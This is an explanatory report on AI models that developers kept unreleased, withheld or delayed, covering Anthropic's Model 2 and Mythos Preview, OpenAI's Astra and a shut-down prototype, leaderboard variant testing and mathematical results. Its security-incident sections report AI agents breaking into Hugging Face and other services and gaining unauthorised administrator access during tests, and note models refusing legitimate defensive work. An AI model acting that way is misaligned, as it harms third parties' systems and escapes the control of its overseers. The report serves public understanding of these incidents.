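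Model 2 also has no system card. Readers have only two comparative scores, some general descriptions and scattered findings in the risk report, whereas for Mythos 5 they can look up a long list of results on coding, hacking, biology and behaviour. The phrase "less capable in others" is especially frustrating, because readers could tell a lot about what kind of model it is if they knew which areas got worse.

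The names "Model 1" and "Model 2" don't mean that Anthropic had exactly two unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, nine days after the report's cut-off, so Anthropic must have been testing some version of Opus 5 by July 15. That version can't have been Model 2, because the card says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, the public configuration of Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement to Axios about "many" exploratory versions implies that there were still more models.

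Outsiders had little chance to check any of this before publication. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, can request an external review of the report but had not done so. METR later published a review. The Next Web reports that an incident is redacted from the public version.

### Why keep it in-house?

Some accounts gave a reason that Anthropic had not given. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, states that Anthropic will not release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The entry, which is labelled as AI-generated, seems to have joined two separate facts from the same report: Anthropic raised a risk rating and had no plans to release Model 2. Anthropic did not connect them in the quoted passage on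 release or in the statement to Axios.

SiliconANGLE also reports that an unreleased model carried out one of three cyberattacks that Anthropic had disclosed from its internal tests. Readers could make the same mistake here, because the article does not identify the model as Model 1 or Model 2.

Safety could still have played a part. Mowshowitz lists it among the plausible reasons, and Anthropic might not want to describe a dangerous ability in public. But Anthropic openly explained why it restricted Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI did the same in August when it slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic could also have sold a risky model in the two configurations it already used for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A model only slightly more capable than Mythos 5 would not obviously need different treatment.

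Anthropic may also want to keep the advantage for itself. Mowshowitz suggests that it may worry about accelerating its competitors, and a company would especially want to keep a model from them if it were very good at AI research. Heavy internal use is consistent with this motive, but equally so with almost any other. Anthropic would have little reason to disclose that it was withholding Model 2 to stay ahead, so its silence isn't strong evidence against this explanation.

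The more ordinary explanation is that Model 2 would not make a very good product. It is worse than Mythos 5 at some things, and its clearest advantage is on problems that only Anthropic has. Releasing it would require more safety testing, another system card and computers to serve it to customers, for a small overall gain. Demand for Anthropic's most capable public model, Fable 5, was also limited. Lü cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that it accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz also sees Fable 5's low adoption as a reason to hold Model 2 back.

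This explanation has the most support because it fits both the test scores and what Anthropic told Axios. It is still an inference, since Anthropic has not said that Model 2 is too specialised or too expensive to sell. Wanting to protect its lead could also have contributed to the decision.

Anthropic's reason for mentioning Model 2 at all is also disputed. Lü sees the disclosure as a message to investors, ahead of the company's stock market listing, that Anthropic was still at the frontier even as cheaper Chinese models caught up. The timing partly supports this reading, but the report would be an odd way to impress investors. In it, Anthropic also admits the long lapse in its biological-weapons filters and describes the new model as only slightly better than the old one.

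### What has happened to Model 2 since?

Anthropic does not appear to have given any update on Model 2. The phrase "do not currently have plans" left open the possibility of a later release. Xinzhiyuan points out that Anthropic had also said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which match or exceed Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal hacking tests, according to their system card. Either could be descended from Model 2 or trained on data that Model 2 generated, but there is no public evidence of a connection. Model 2's lead on the general index was only about a month, so it may well have fallen behind the models that customers can buy.

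On November 24, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had far stronger unreleased models. Many employees reportedly doubted that their companies could release the most powerful ones safely. Raw Story does not name Model 2, and the sources were more likely describing something newer, since Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic may still be using Model 2, or it may have replaced it with one of the stronger models.

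## Which other models have been withheld, delayed or abandoned, and why?

Anthropic has not explained why it keeps Model 2 in-house. For several other models, the developer or the press has given a reason, usually danger, disappointing performance or a wish not to speed up the competition. Companies speak on the record but have an interest in looking responsible and successful. Unnamed sources may be more candid, but readers can't judge their knowledge or motives.

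| Model | What the developer did | Reason | Who gave the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Kept it for research, then began selling Claude in 2023 | Caution about pushing the field forward | Company |
| Arrakis (OpenAI, 2023) | Dropped it | It ran less efficiently than expected | Press, from unnamed sources |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, 2025) | Used it to teach smaller models but did not release it | At first, unfinished training; later, weak performance | Company for the first, press for the second |
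| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Gave it only to selected partners | Hacking ability | Company |
| Unnamed research prototype (OpenAI, 2026) | Shut it down | It took part in a cyberattack | Company |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Delayed it by some weeks | Hacking ability and an earlier security incident | Company |

### Risk of misuse: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, largely because of its hacking skills. In the company's tests, the model found zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Both attackers and defenders want these skills.

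Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits worried Anthropic's testers most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's comparison of the model with Opus 4.6, its previous best. Both models tried to exploit flaws in Firefox that its developers had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29.

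These are Anthropic's own results, but outsiders could check some of the discoveries. One of its researchers said the company had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone remotely crash a server running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found what looks like the matching fix, dated March 25, in code of about that age. Maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl had also noticed that AI-assisted bug reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good, though they were not describing Mythos Preview in particular.

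Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received the model as launch partners. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the company also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use. Under the terms, they could use the model only for cybersecurity.

In April, Anthropic said it needed new safeguards before a wider release. In a passage that Willison quotes, it planned to test them on a less dangerous Opus model and eventually offer models of Mythos's class to everyone. On May 28, it reported "swift progress" on the safeguards, according to Insurance Journal. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, it released Fable 5.

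*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, a company executive, attributed the timing of Fable 5's release to greater confidence in the safeguards. Early data suggested that at least 95% of sessions ran on Fable 5 without passing any requests to the older model. Penn acknowledged that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first.

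Fable 5 is a newer model, so its release did not strictly reverse Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview. According to notices on its launch page, Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then restored it.

### Risk of misuse: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra for a similar reason four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It defines that level in its Preparedness Framework, its own safety policy. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

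- The model finds zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and builds working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it devises a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carries it out from start to finish.

OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

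OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. A spokesperson said that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because of that pause and then because of extra safety work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was or how much of it was due to Astra's hacking ability.

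In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that many Astra workloads were still paused. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work with experts, Astra built an attack that took control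 of a computer when the browser opened a web file.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra was dangerous had therefore grown stronger during the delay, but the company released the model two days later, arguing that better safeguards now reduced the risk enough. In tests using requests designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, without the usual safeguards, in which Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

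OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, starting with selected organisations. Paying customers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use its full hacking abilities. OpenAI declined to name the companies in the group.

Restrictions like these also hurt defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its limits would prevent some legitimate security work. In July, Anthropic's models had already refused to help Hugging Face respond to the attack, and it had to use an open Chinese model instead, according to Forlini.

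### Cost and distillation: Llama 4 Behemoth

Llama 4 Behemoth seemed too expensive to offer to customers but useful for training smaller models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 5, 2025) announced the release of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth as their teacher.

Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights and used 288 billion of them for each token, while Maverick used 17 billion. The computation needed for each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights used, so Behemoth would have needed about 17 times as much computation as Maverick to write the same answer.

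When a training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," ordinary training rewards a model for predicting "Paris" after the first five words. A teacher model also supplies probabilities for every possible next word, so the student learns which other continuations are reasonable. Meta said it trained the student on both the actual next word and the teacher's probabilities, and adjusted the balance between them during training. According to Meta, it obtained Behemoth's predictions for most of the text while Behemoth was still in pretraining, which spread out the computation.

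Meta's stated reason for withholding Behemoth was that the model was still training, not its cost. Meta also said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, so those scores came from an unfinished version.

In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had moved its internal target for releasing Behemoth from April to June, and then to autumn or later. According to Capital Brief, the Journal's unnamed sources said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. Nusca (2025) notes in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly promised those dates.

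The New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because of poor internal performance. Analytics India Magazine, which relays the report, adds that teams stopped testing the model after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab. *The Llama 4 Herd* (January 2026), a compilation of public information, still lists Behemoth only as a preview. Meta does not appear to have announced that it cancelled the model.

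The reports of weak performance don't necessarily contradict Meta's test scores. Meta claimed the best results only among models that do not reason at length before answering, and only in certain subjects. Its engineers may also have expected more from a model of that size. Disappointing results are therefore the best-supported explanation for what happened to Behemoth, although its running cost would have made a modest improvement even harder to justify. Meta still benefited from the project because it had already used Behemoth to train Maverick.

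### Disappointing results: Arrakis

The best-known report of a cancelled OpenAI model is about Arrakis. The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI's engineers had begun work on it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT became popular. OpenAI had already finished GPT-4 and wanted Arrakis to make the chatbot cheaper to run. Success would also have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce new models while the two companies were completing a $10 billion deal.

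By the middle of 2023, OpenAI had dropped the planned launch of Arrakis because the model did not run as efficiently as expected, according to "people with knowledge of the situation". The sources apparently did not object to its intelligence, but a model meant to save money can fail as a product even if it answers well.

The evidence for Arrakis is weaker than for Behemoth. The details are specific and plausible, but they all come from unnamed sources cited by one outlet, The Information. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project*, repeats that report, so it isn't a second confirmation. Meta confirmed that Behemoth existed, and two newspapers separately reported problems with it.

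Companies have little reason to announce failures like this one, since they may never have disclosed that the model existed and an announcement would benefit only their competitors. The known cases are therefore probably a small and unrepresentative sample, weighted towards companies whose employees talk to reporters.

### A prototype shut down after an attack

OpenAI did disclose one model that it took out of use. The model, which was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, took part alongside Sol in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model" on July 21, which suggested that customers would eventually get it. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

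OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It did not say it had deleted the model, so the company could presumably use it again. The attack explains why OpenAI stopped using the prototype, but not why the company never released it to the public.

### Early caution: the first Claude

Long before Mythos Preview, Anthropic withheld the first version of Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

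Anthropic's concern in 2022 was that releasing an impressive chatbot could encourage other companies to move faster, even if nobody misused it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained an enormous lead in public attention, so Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by waiting. That makes its stated reason more believable, although Anthropic was also a young company that might not have been ready to run a popular product.

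Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Critics can reasonably answer that every company in a race could make the same argument.

### Is safety the real reason?

Withholding a model for a real safety reason can also help the developer's business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites TechCrunch. OpenAI then limited its own GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders". Willison agrees that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to attract attention, but he thought Anthropic's caution over Mythos was justified.

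Later events support Willison. OpenAI had a strong incentive to dismiss a rival's warning, yet in August it reported similar abilities in its own model and restricted them too. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, though it doesn't prove that the danger was Anthropic's only reason. The company's own wording leaves room for others, since Cheng and colleagues call the model's skill at writing exploits "one of our primary motivations".

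Anthropic may also have limited access to Mythos Preview because it was short of computing power. It charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 costs $10 and $50. If the prices roughly reflect running costs, Anthropic might have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to everybody in April, and a cheaper model might have helped make the June release possible. This is only an inference, because companies can set prices for many reasons. A shortage also wouldn't explain why partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, since Anthropic could have limited how much each customer used instead.

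Anthropic may also have wanted an advantage over its rivals. Its own staff had Mythos Preview from February and could use it for much more than security. But the launch partners included Google, a direct competitor, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the model from rivals. The terms did, however, prevent Google from using it for general AI research.

OpenAI also had mixed motives. It regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, so giving trusted defenders special access to Astra is also a way to win customers. The pause in training is harder to explain as a sales tactic, because it delayed OpenAI's future models while competitors kept working. OpenAI needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack, but it could have tried to do that with a less disruptive gesture.

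OpenAI's decision is easier for outsiders to judge than Anthropic's. OpenAI applied a written threshold, though it decided for itself whether Astra met it. Anthropic states in a footnote that its safety policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic may deserve credit for going beyond its own rules, but doing so also meant there was no published standard for when the restriction should end.

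Commercial pressure gives more reason to question the later releases than to question the original restrictions. Nolan notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing for business customers. A company in that position could be tempted to decide too early that its safeguards are good enough.

Private records could settle much of this. Anthropic's running costs and spare computing capacity in April would show whether it could have offered Mythos Preview widely. Tests of the April and June safeguards against the same attacks would show how much the safeguards improved. If the April safeguards already worked about as well, safety would explain less of the wait. Dated notes from the decision would also help, especially any written before the company knew how the public would react.

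Without such records, cases where safety and profit conflict are the most informative. A company's safety reason would be fairly convincing if it withheld a model that was cheap to run and certain to sell. A commercial motive would become more likely if it kept a model restricted long after rivals had safely sold equally capable ones. Neither Mythos Preview nor Astra fits either description well, because customers got a model comparable to Mythos Preview within about two months, and Astra itself within about a month.

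## Where have unreleased models shown up in public?

Outsiders sometimes encounter an unreleased model before its developer has said anything about it. Visitors to a ranking website may vote on its answers, or mathematicians may check its proofs. In July 2026, another company found an unreleased model inside its own servers. Outsiders get some evidence of their own this way, but they usually still need the developer to identify the model.

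### Anonymous models on a public leaderboard

The best-known ranking site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates players' strength from their wins and losses against each other. On the site's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

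Developers also enter models they have not released. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published rules for this in March 2024. The current version, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test an unreleased model with its name hidden. Each model appears under its own made-up label. Once it has enough votes, the site tells the developer the score privately and takes the model down. LMArena, as the site called itself in 2025, said the labels help companies "experiment and learn about what to release publicly".

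In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of this testing took place. Their full dataset covers two million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private models, they used about 5,800 contests that they collected from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in March, just before it released Llama 4. They attributed ten to Google and one to the start-up Reka. The site's separate leaderboard for models that can read images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

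These counts are estimates. A model can be wrong about who made it, especially if it was trained on text from another company's model. But a small sample could miss variants, and the count leaves out other specialised leaderboards, so Singh and colleagues think the true number is probably higher. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and say they began investigating after noticing the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

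LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the study but not its finding that Meta tested 27 variants. Meta released only two Llama 4 models that April, so most of the 27 were presumably candidates it rejected.

One of Meta's unreleased variants did reach the public rankings. Meta had customised this version of Llama 4 Maverick to appeal to human voters, and it differed from the version people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the contests for people to inspect, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened their rules.

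### How picking the best variant raises a score

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will tend to get a higher score than it would by testing one, even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical models, each of which would win half its contests against typical opponents in the long run, and each gets 1,000 votes. Luck alone will typically move a model's total about 16 wins above or below 500, and the luckiest of the ten will usually have around 524. If the company publishes only that result, its model will appear to be about 17 rating points better than its equals.

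| Identical variants tested | Typical best result out of 1,000 votes | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 points |
| 3 | 513 | 9 points |
| 10 | 524 | 17 points |
| 27 | 532 | 22 points |

The luck does not carry over to new votes. If the best of the ten models gets another 1,000 votes after its release, it will probably win about half of them, and its apparent lead will shrink to about 8 points. After 9,000 new votes, the lead would be less than 2 points.

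Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two copies of the same Cohere model under different labels. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the gap is statistical noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from that noise.

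The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 from testing twenty. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The coin-toss method gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is much more plausible for variants of equal quality.

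Real variants, however, differ in quality. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both strong candidates in the company's own tests, they scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. LMArena argues that it is good to help a developer find its best model, which would be true if voters always preferred the more capable model. But the customised Maverick shows that a developer can instead aim for whatever wins votes.

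Private testing also gives developers training data, because they receive the requests that visitors type. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained without data from the site had a win rate of 23.5% on a related test, ArenaHard, while a model that got 70% of its training data from the site had a win rate of 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

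Singh and colleagues also call the practice an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public for a year, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025. But it also promised that a future version of the rules would say explicitly that everyone may test several variants. A small laboratory could easily have learned from the old rules that anonymous testing existed without realising that it could enter 27 models at once.

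### The leaderboard's rules now

Under Arena's rules, last updated on April 30, 2026, all developers may test multiple variants before a release, as far as the site's capacity allows. A test normally runs until the model has at least 1,000 votes, but the developer can withdraw the model earlier. The site doesn't publish the scores of models that stay unreleased.

If a developer later releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This deals with the lucky-winner problem fairly well, though the rules don't set a number of votes. In 2025 LMArena planned to apply such a label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, so the rule it adopted is broader.

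A developer can also put a model on the public leaderboard shortly before release if it publicly promises that everyone will be able to use the model within two weeks of the score and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. These conditions would have applied to the customised Maverick.

Arena did not adopt the strictest proposals from Singh and colleagues, who wanted it to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. An unfamiliar name on the site could therefore be next month's flagship model or one of many minor variants of a model that will never be released, and visitors have no reliable way to tell.

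### Mathematical results

Developers have more reason to talk about an unreleased model when it solves a famous problem. In an early example, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The model solved five of the six problems without internet access or other tools, and former medallists graded its answers for OpenAI. The company said the model was separate from the then-upcoming GPT-5, and that it did not plan to release anything so good at mathematics for several months. OpenAI does not appear to have released that model since.

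In 2026 unreleased models moved from school contests to research problems.

| Result | Date | Model | Who described the model this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better bound on the zeros of the zeta function | August | "Unreleased research version of Claude" | Anthropic |
| Solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | September | Unreleased OpenAI model | Willison |
| Faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths | October | Internal Anthropic model | The paper's authors |
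| Hundreds of other mathematical results | October | Unreleased OpenAI model | Axios |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November | Unreleased "research" version of Claude | Axios |

The August result, on the Riemann hypothesis, is the best documented. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis is that the important ones all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had raised that minimum to 67.2%.

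A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked the model to attempt the whole hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The staff member mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Anthropic published the paper, detailed transcripts and a computer-checkable version of the proof, and reported that the model had produced 31 million tokens of text. Outsiders can follow much of how the model approached the problem, but Anthropic did not name the model or say how it differed from the Claude that customers had. It could have been Model 2 or a different model.

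OpenAI's September result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI used an unreleased model. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra five days earlier, so the model was presumably a different one, or at least a version of Astra that customers did not have.

A proof is good evidence of a model's ability only if outsiders know how much help the model had. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, disputes the credit for the Navier–Stokes solution, while OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Checking the proof would not settle the dispute, because a proof can be correct no matter who found it.

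In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science. One was that checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero (3SUM) must take time that grows roughly as the square of the list's length. The other was that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network (APSP) must take time that grows roughly as the cube of the number of points. The new methods lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

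For a list of a million numbers, that change in the exponent saves only about 1%, and the method's extra complexity would outweigh that saving. The result matters because researchers had relied on the two assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution.

An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof. Williams and Josh Alman, another computer scientist, then made it readable, added missing references and strengthened the result. They say on the paper's first page that they did not find the proof themselves, so the evidence that an unreleased model found it comes partly from people outside the company. But they learned where the proof came from when they received it and did not watch the model find it.

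The result may not have required an unreleased model. One of the two authors has since argued that a public Claude model could have reached it in about two prompts, given two older papers and a former student's notes on the same approach. That argument relies on hindsight, since it is much easier to choose the right notes after seeing the answer.

Alpöge announced the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that he published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), he released only the Lean version because a full written argument would be extremely long and he had not yet mastered all the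 mathematics.

Both of these news reports call the model simply Claude. Four days later, Mills (2026) wrote in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that it was an unreleased "research" version, but did not say where this detail came from. The detail is very plausible, since Anthropic had used a model with the same description in August, but the two results could have come from different models. The public does not know how many unreleased models produced Anthropic's three results.

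The timing of the November announcement also depended on the company. Alpöge finished the proof late on a Sunday and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. The shares began trading that Thursday, and Alpöge published on the Friday. He acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically. The delay was only five days, but a company could presumably hold back a result for longer without outsiders knowing it existed.

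Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have linked any of these 2026 research models to a product. Customers may be using one of them under another name, or a model developed from one.

A spectacular result doesn't prove that someone used a hidden model, either. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts how Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which anyone could already pay to use. The zeta result a few weeks later came from an unreleased model, but someone who saw only the mathematics could not have told which result came from which kind of model.

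### Security incidents

A developer chooses when to announce a proof, but it has less control over the news when its model breaks into another organization's computers. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The public learned about the models behind it in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems, and it did not know which model was responsible |
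| July 21 | OpenAI | The models were OpenAI's: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The stronger model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release |
| August 26 | OpenAI | The prototype, rather than Sol, was the main cause of the break-in |

Hugging Face therefore told the public first, and Willison dates OpenAI's admission to five days later. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it could not identify the model. Everything the public knows about the prototype's role comes from OpenAI.

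The version of Sol used in the attack differed from the one customers used. OpenAI says it had made all the models involved less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that normally block such work. By the usual definition, the attack therefore involved an unreleased model and an unreleased variant of Sol.

OpenAI might have disclosed the attack even without Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's security team had also noticed the unusual activity, and the company later volunteered, in July, that its models had also got into accounts on four other online services during the incident. Nobody outside the company seems to have known this.

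Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI's technical report in August also described a separate test on July 19, in which another internal model, from the same family as Astra, gained unauthorised administrator access to some of the company's own systems. The public learned of this more than five weeks after it happened. Axios does not say whether that model was an early version of the Astra that customers later received or a related model that OpenAI kept internal.

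The same report revealed that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents on June 27, and they decided not to stop the test. An internal team had seen agents going online without permission about a month earlier. The public learned of this only after the attack. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's network, the company would have had much less reason to publish anything beyond what the law required.

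Anthropic disclosed attacks by its models only after the Hugging Face case. Axios reports that in the following weeks both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. SiliconANGLE attributes one of the Anthropic attacks to an unreleased model. The others may have involved models that were unreleased at the time but later went on sale.

The timing has at least two innocent explanations. Anthropic and Meta may have searched their records because of what happened at OpenAI and found incidents they had overlooked. Or they may have already known about the incidents and decided that the public would now want to hear about them. In either case, the information about both companies came out because of OpenAI's very visible failure.

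These disclosures are probably incomplete, since an incident is missing from the public version of Anthropic's August risk report. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, but gives only one example, the Hugging Face attack.

More information about OpenAI's models may come out through the courts. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. Investigators could use those documents to check OpenAI's account of the prototype, which Hugging Face could not do with its own records.

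## How far ahead of public models are the internal ones?

The gap between a company's best internal model and public models can be in time, capability, or practical value. Staff may get the model weeks or months before customers do. It may do better on the same tests. It may also help the company write software and run experiments in ways that rivals can't match yet.

How early engineers get a model can differ from how much better it is than the public one. They could have a model for six months before its release that is barely better than the one on sale. They could also get a far better model only three weeks before its release, and spend most of that time learning what to do with it.

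### How long staff have a model before customers

Companies usually publish a model's release date but not the date staff began using it. In the table, each gap therefore starts from the earliest date on record for that model, which often isn't when that use began. For models still unreleased, the gap runs to early December 2026.

| Model | Earliest date on record | Outside access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
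| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026, first staff use | Partners on April 7; Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone on June 9 | 6 weeks to partners, 15 weeks to a public equivalent |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | July 20, 2026, training experiments | From September 3 | At least 6 weeks |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 15, 2026, heavy staff use | None announced | At least 20 weeks |
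| "Next-generation model" (OpenAI) | September 8, 2026, mathematical result | None announced | At least 12 weeks |

Mythos Preview is the only one of the five with a published date for first staff use, and staff got an early version that day. GPT-4's seven months are counted from the end of training, which is consistent with the six months that Stix and colleagues say it was available inside OpenAI.

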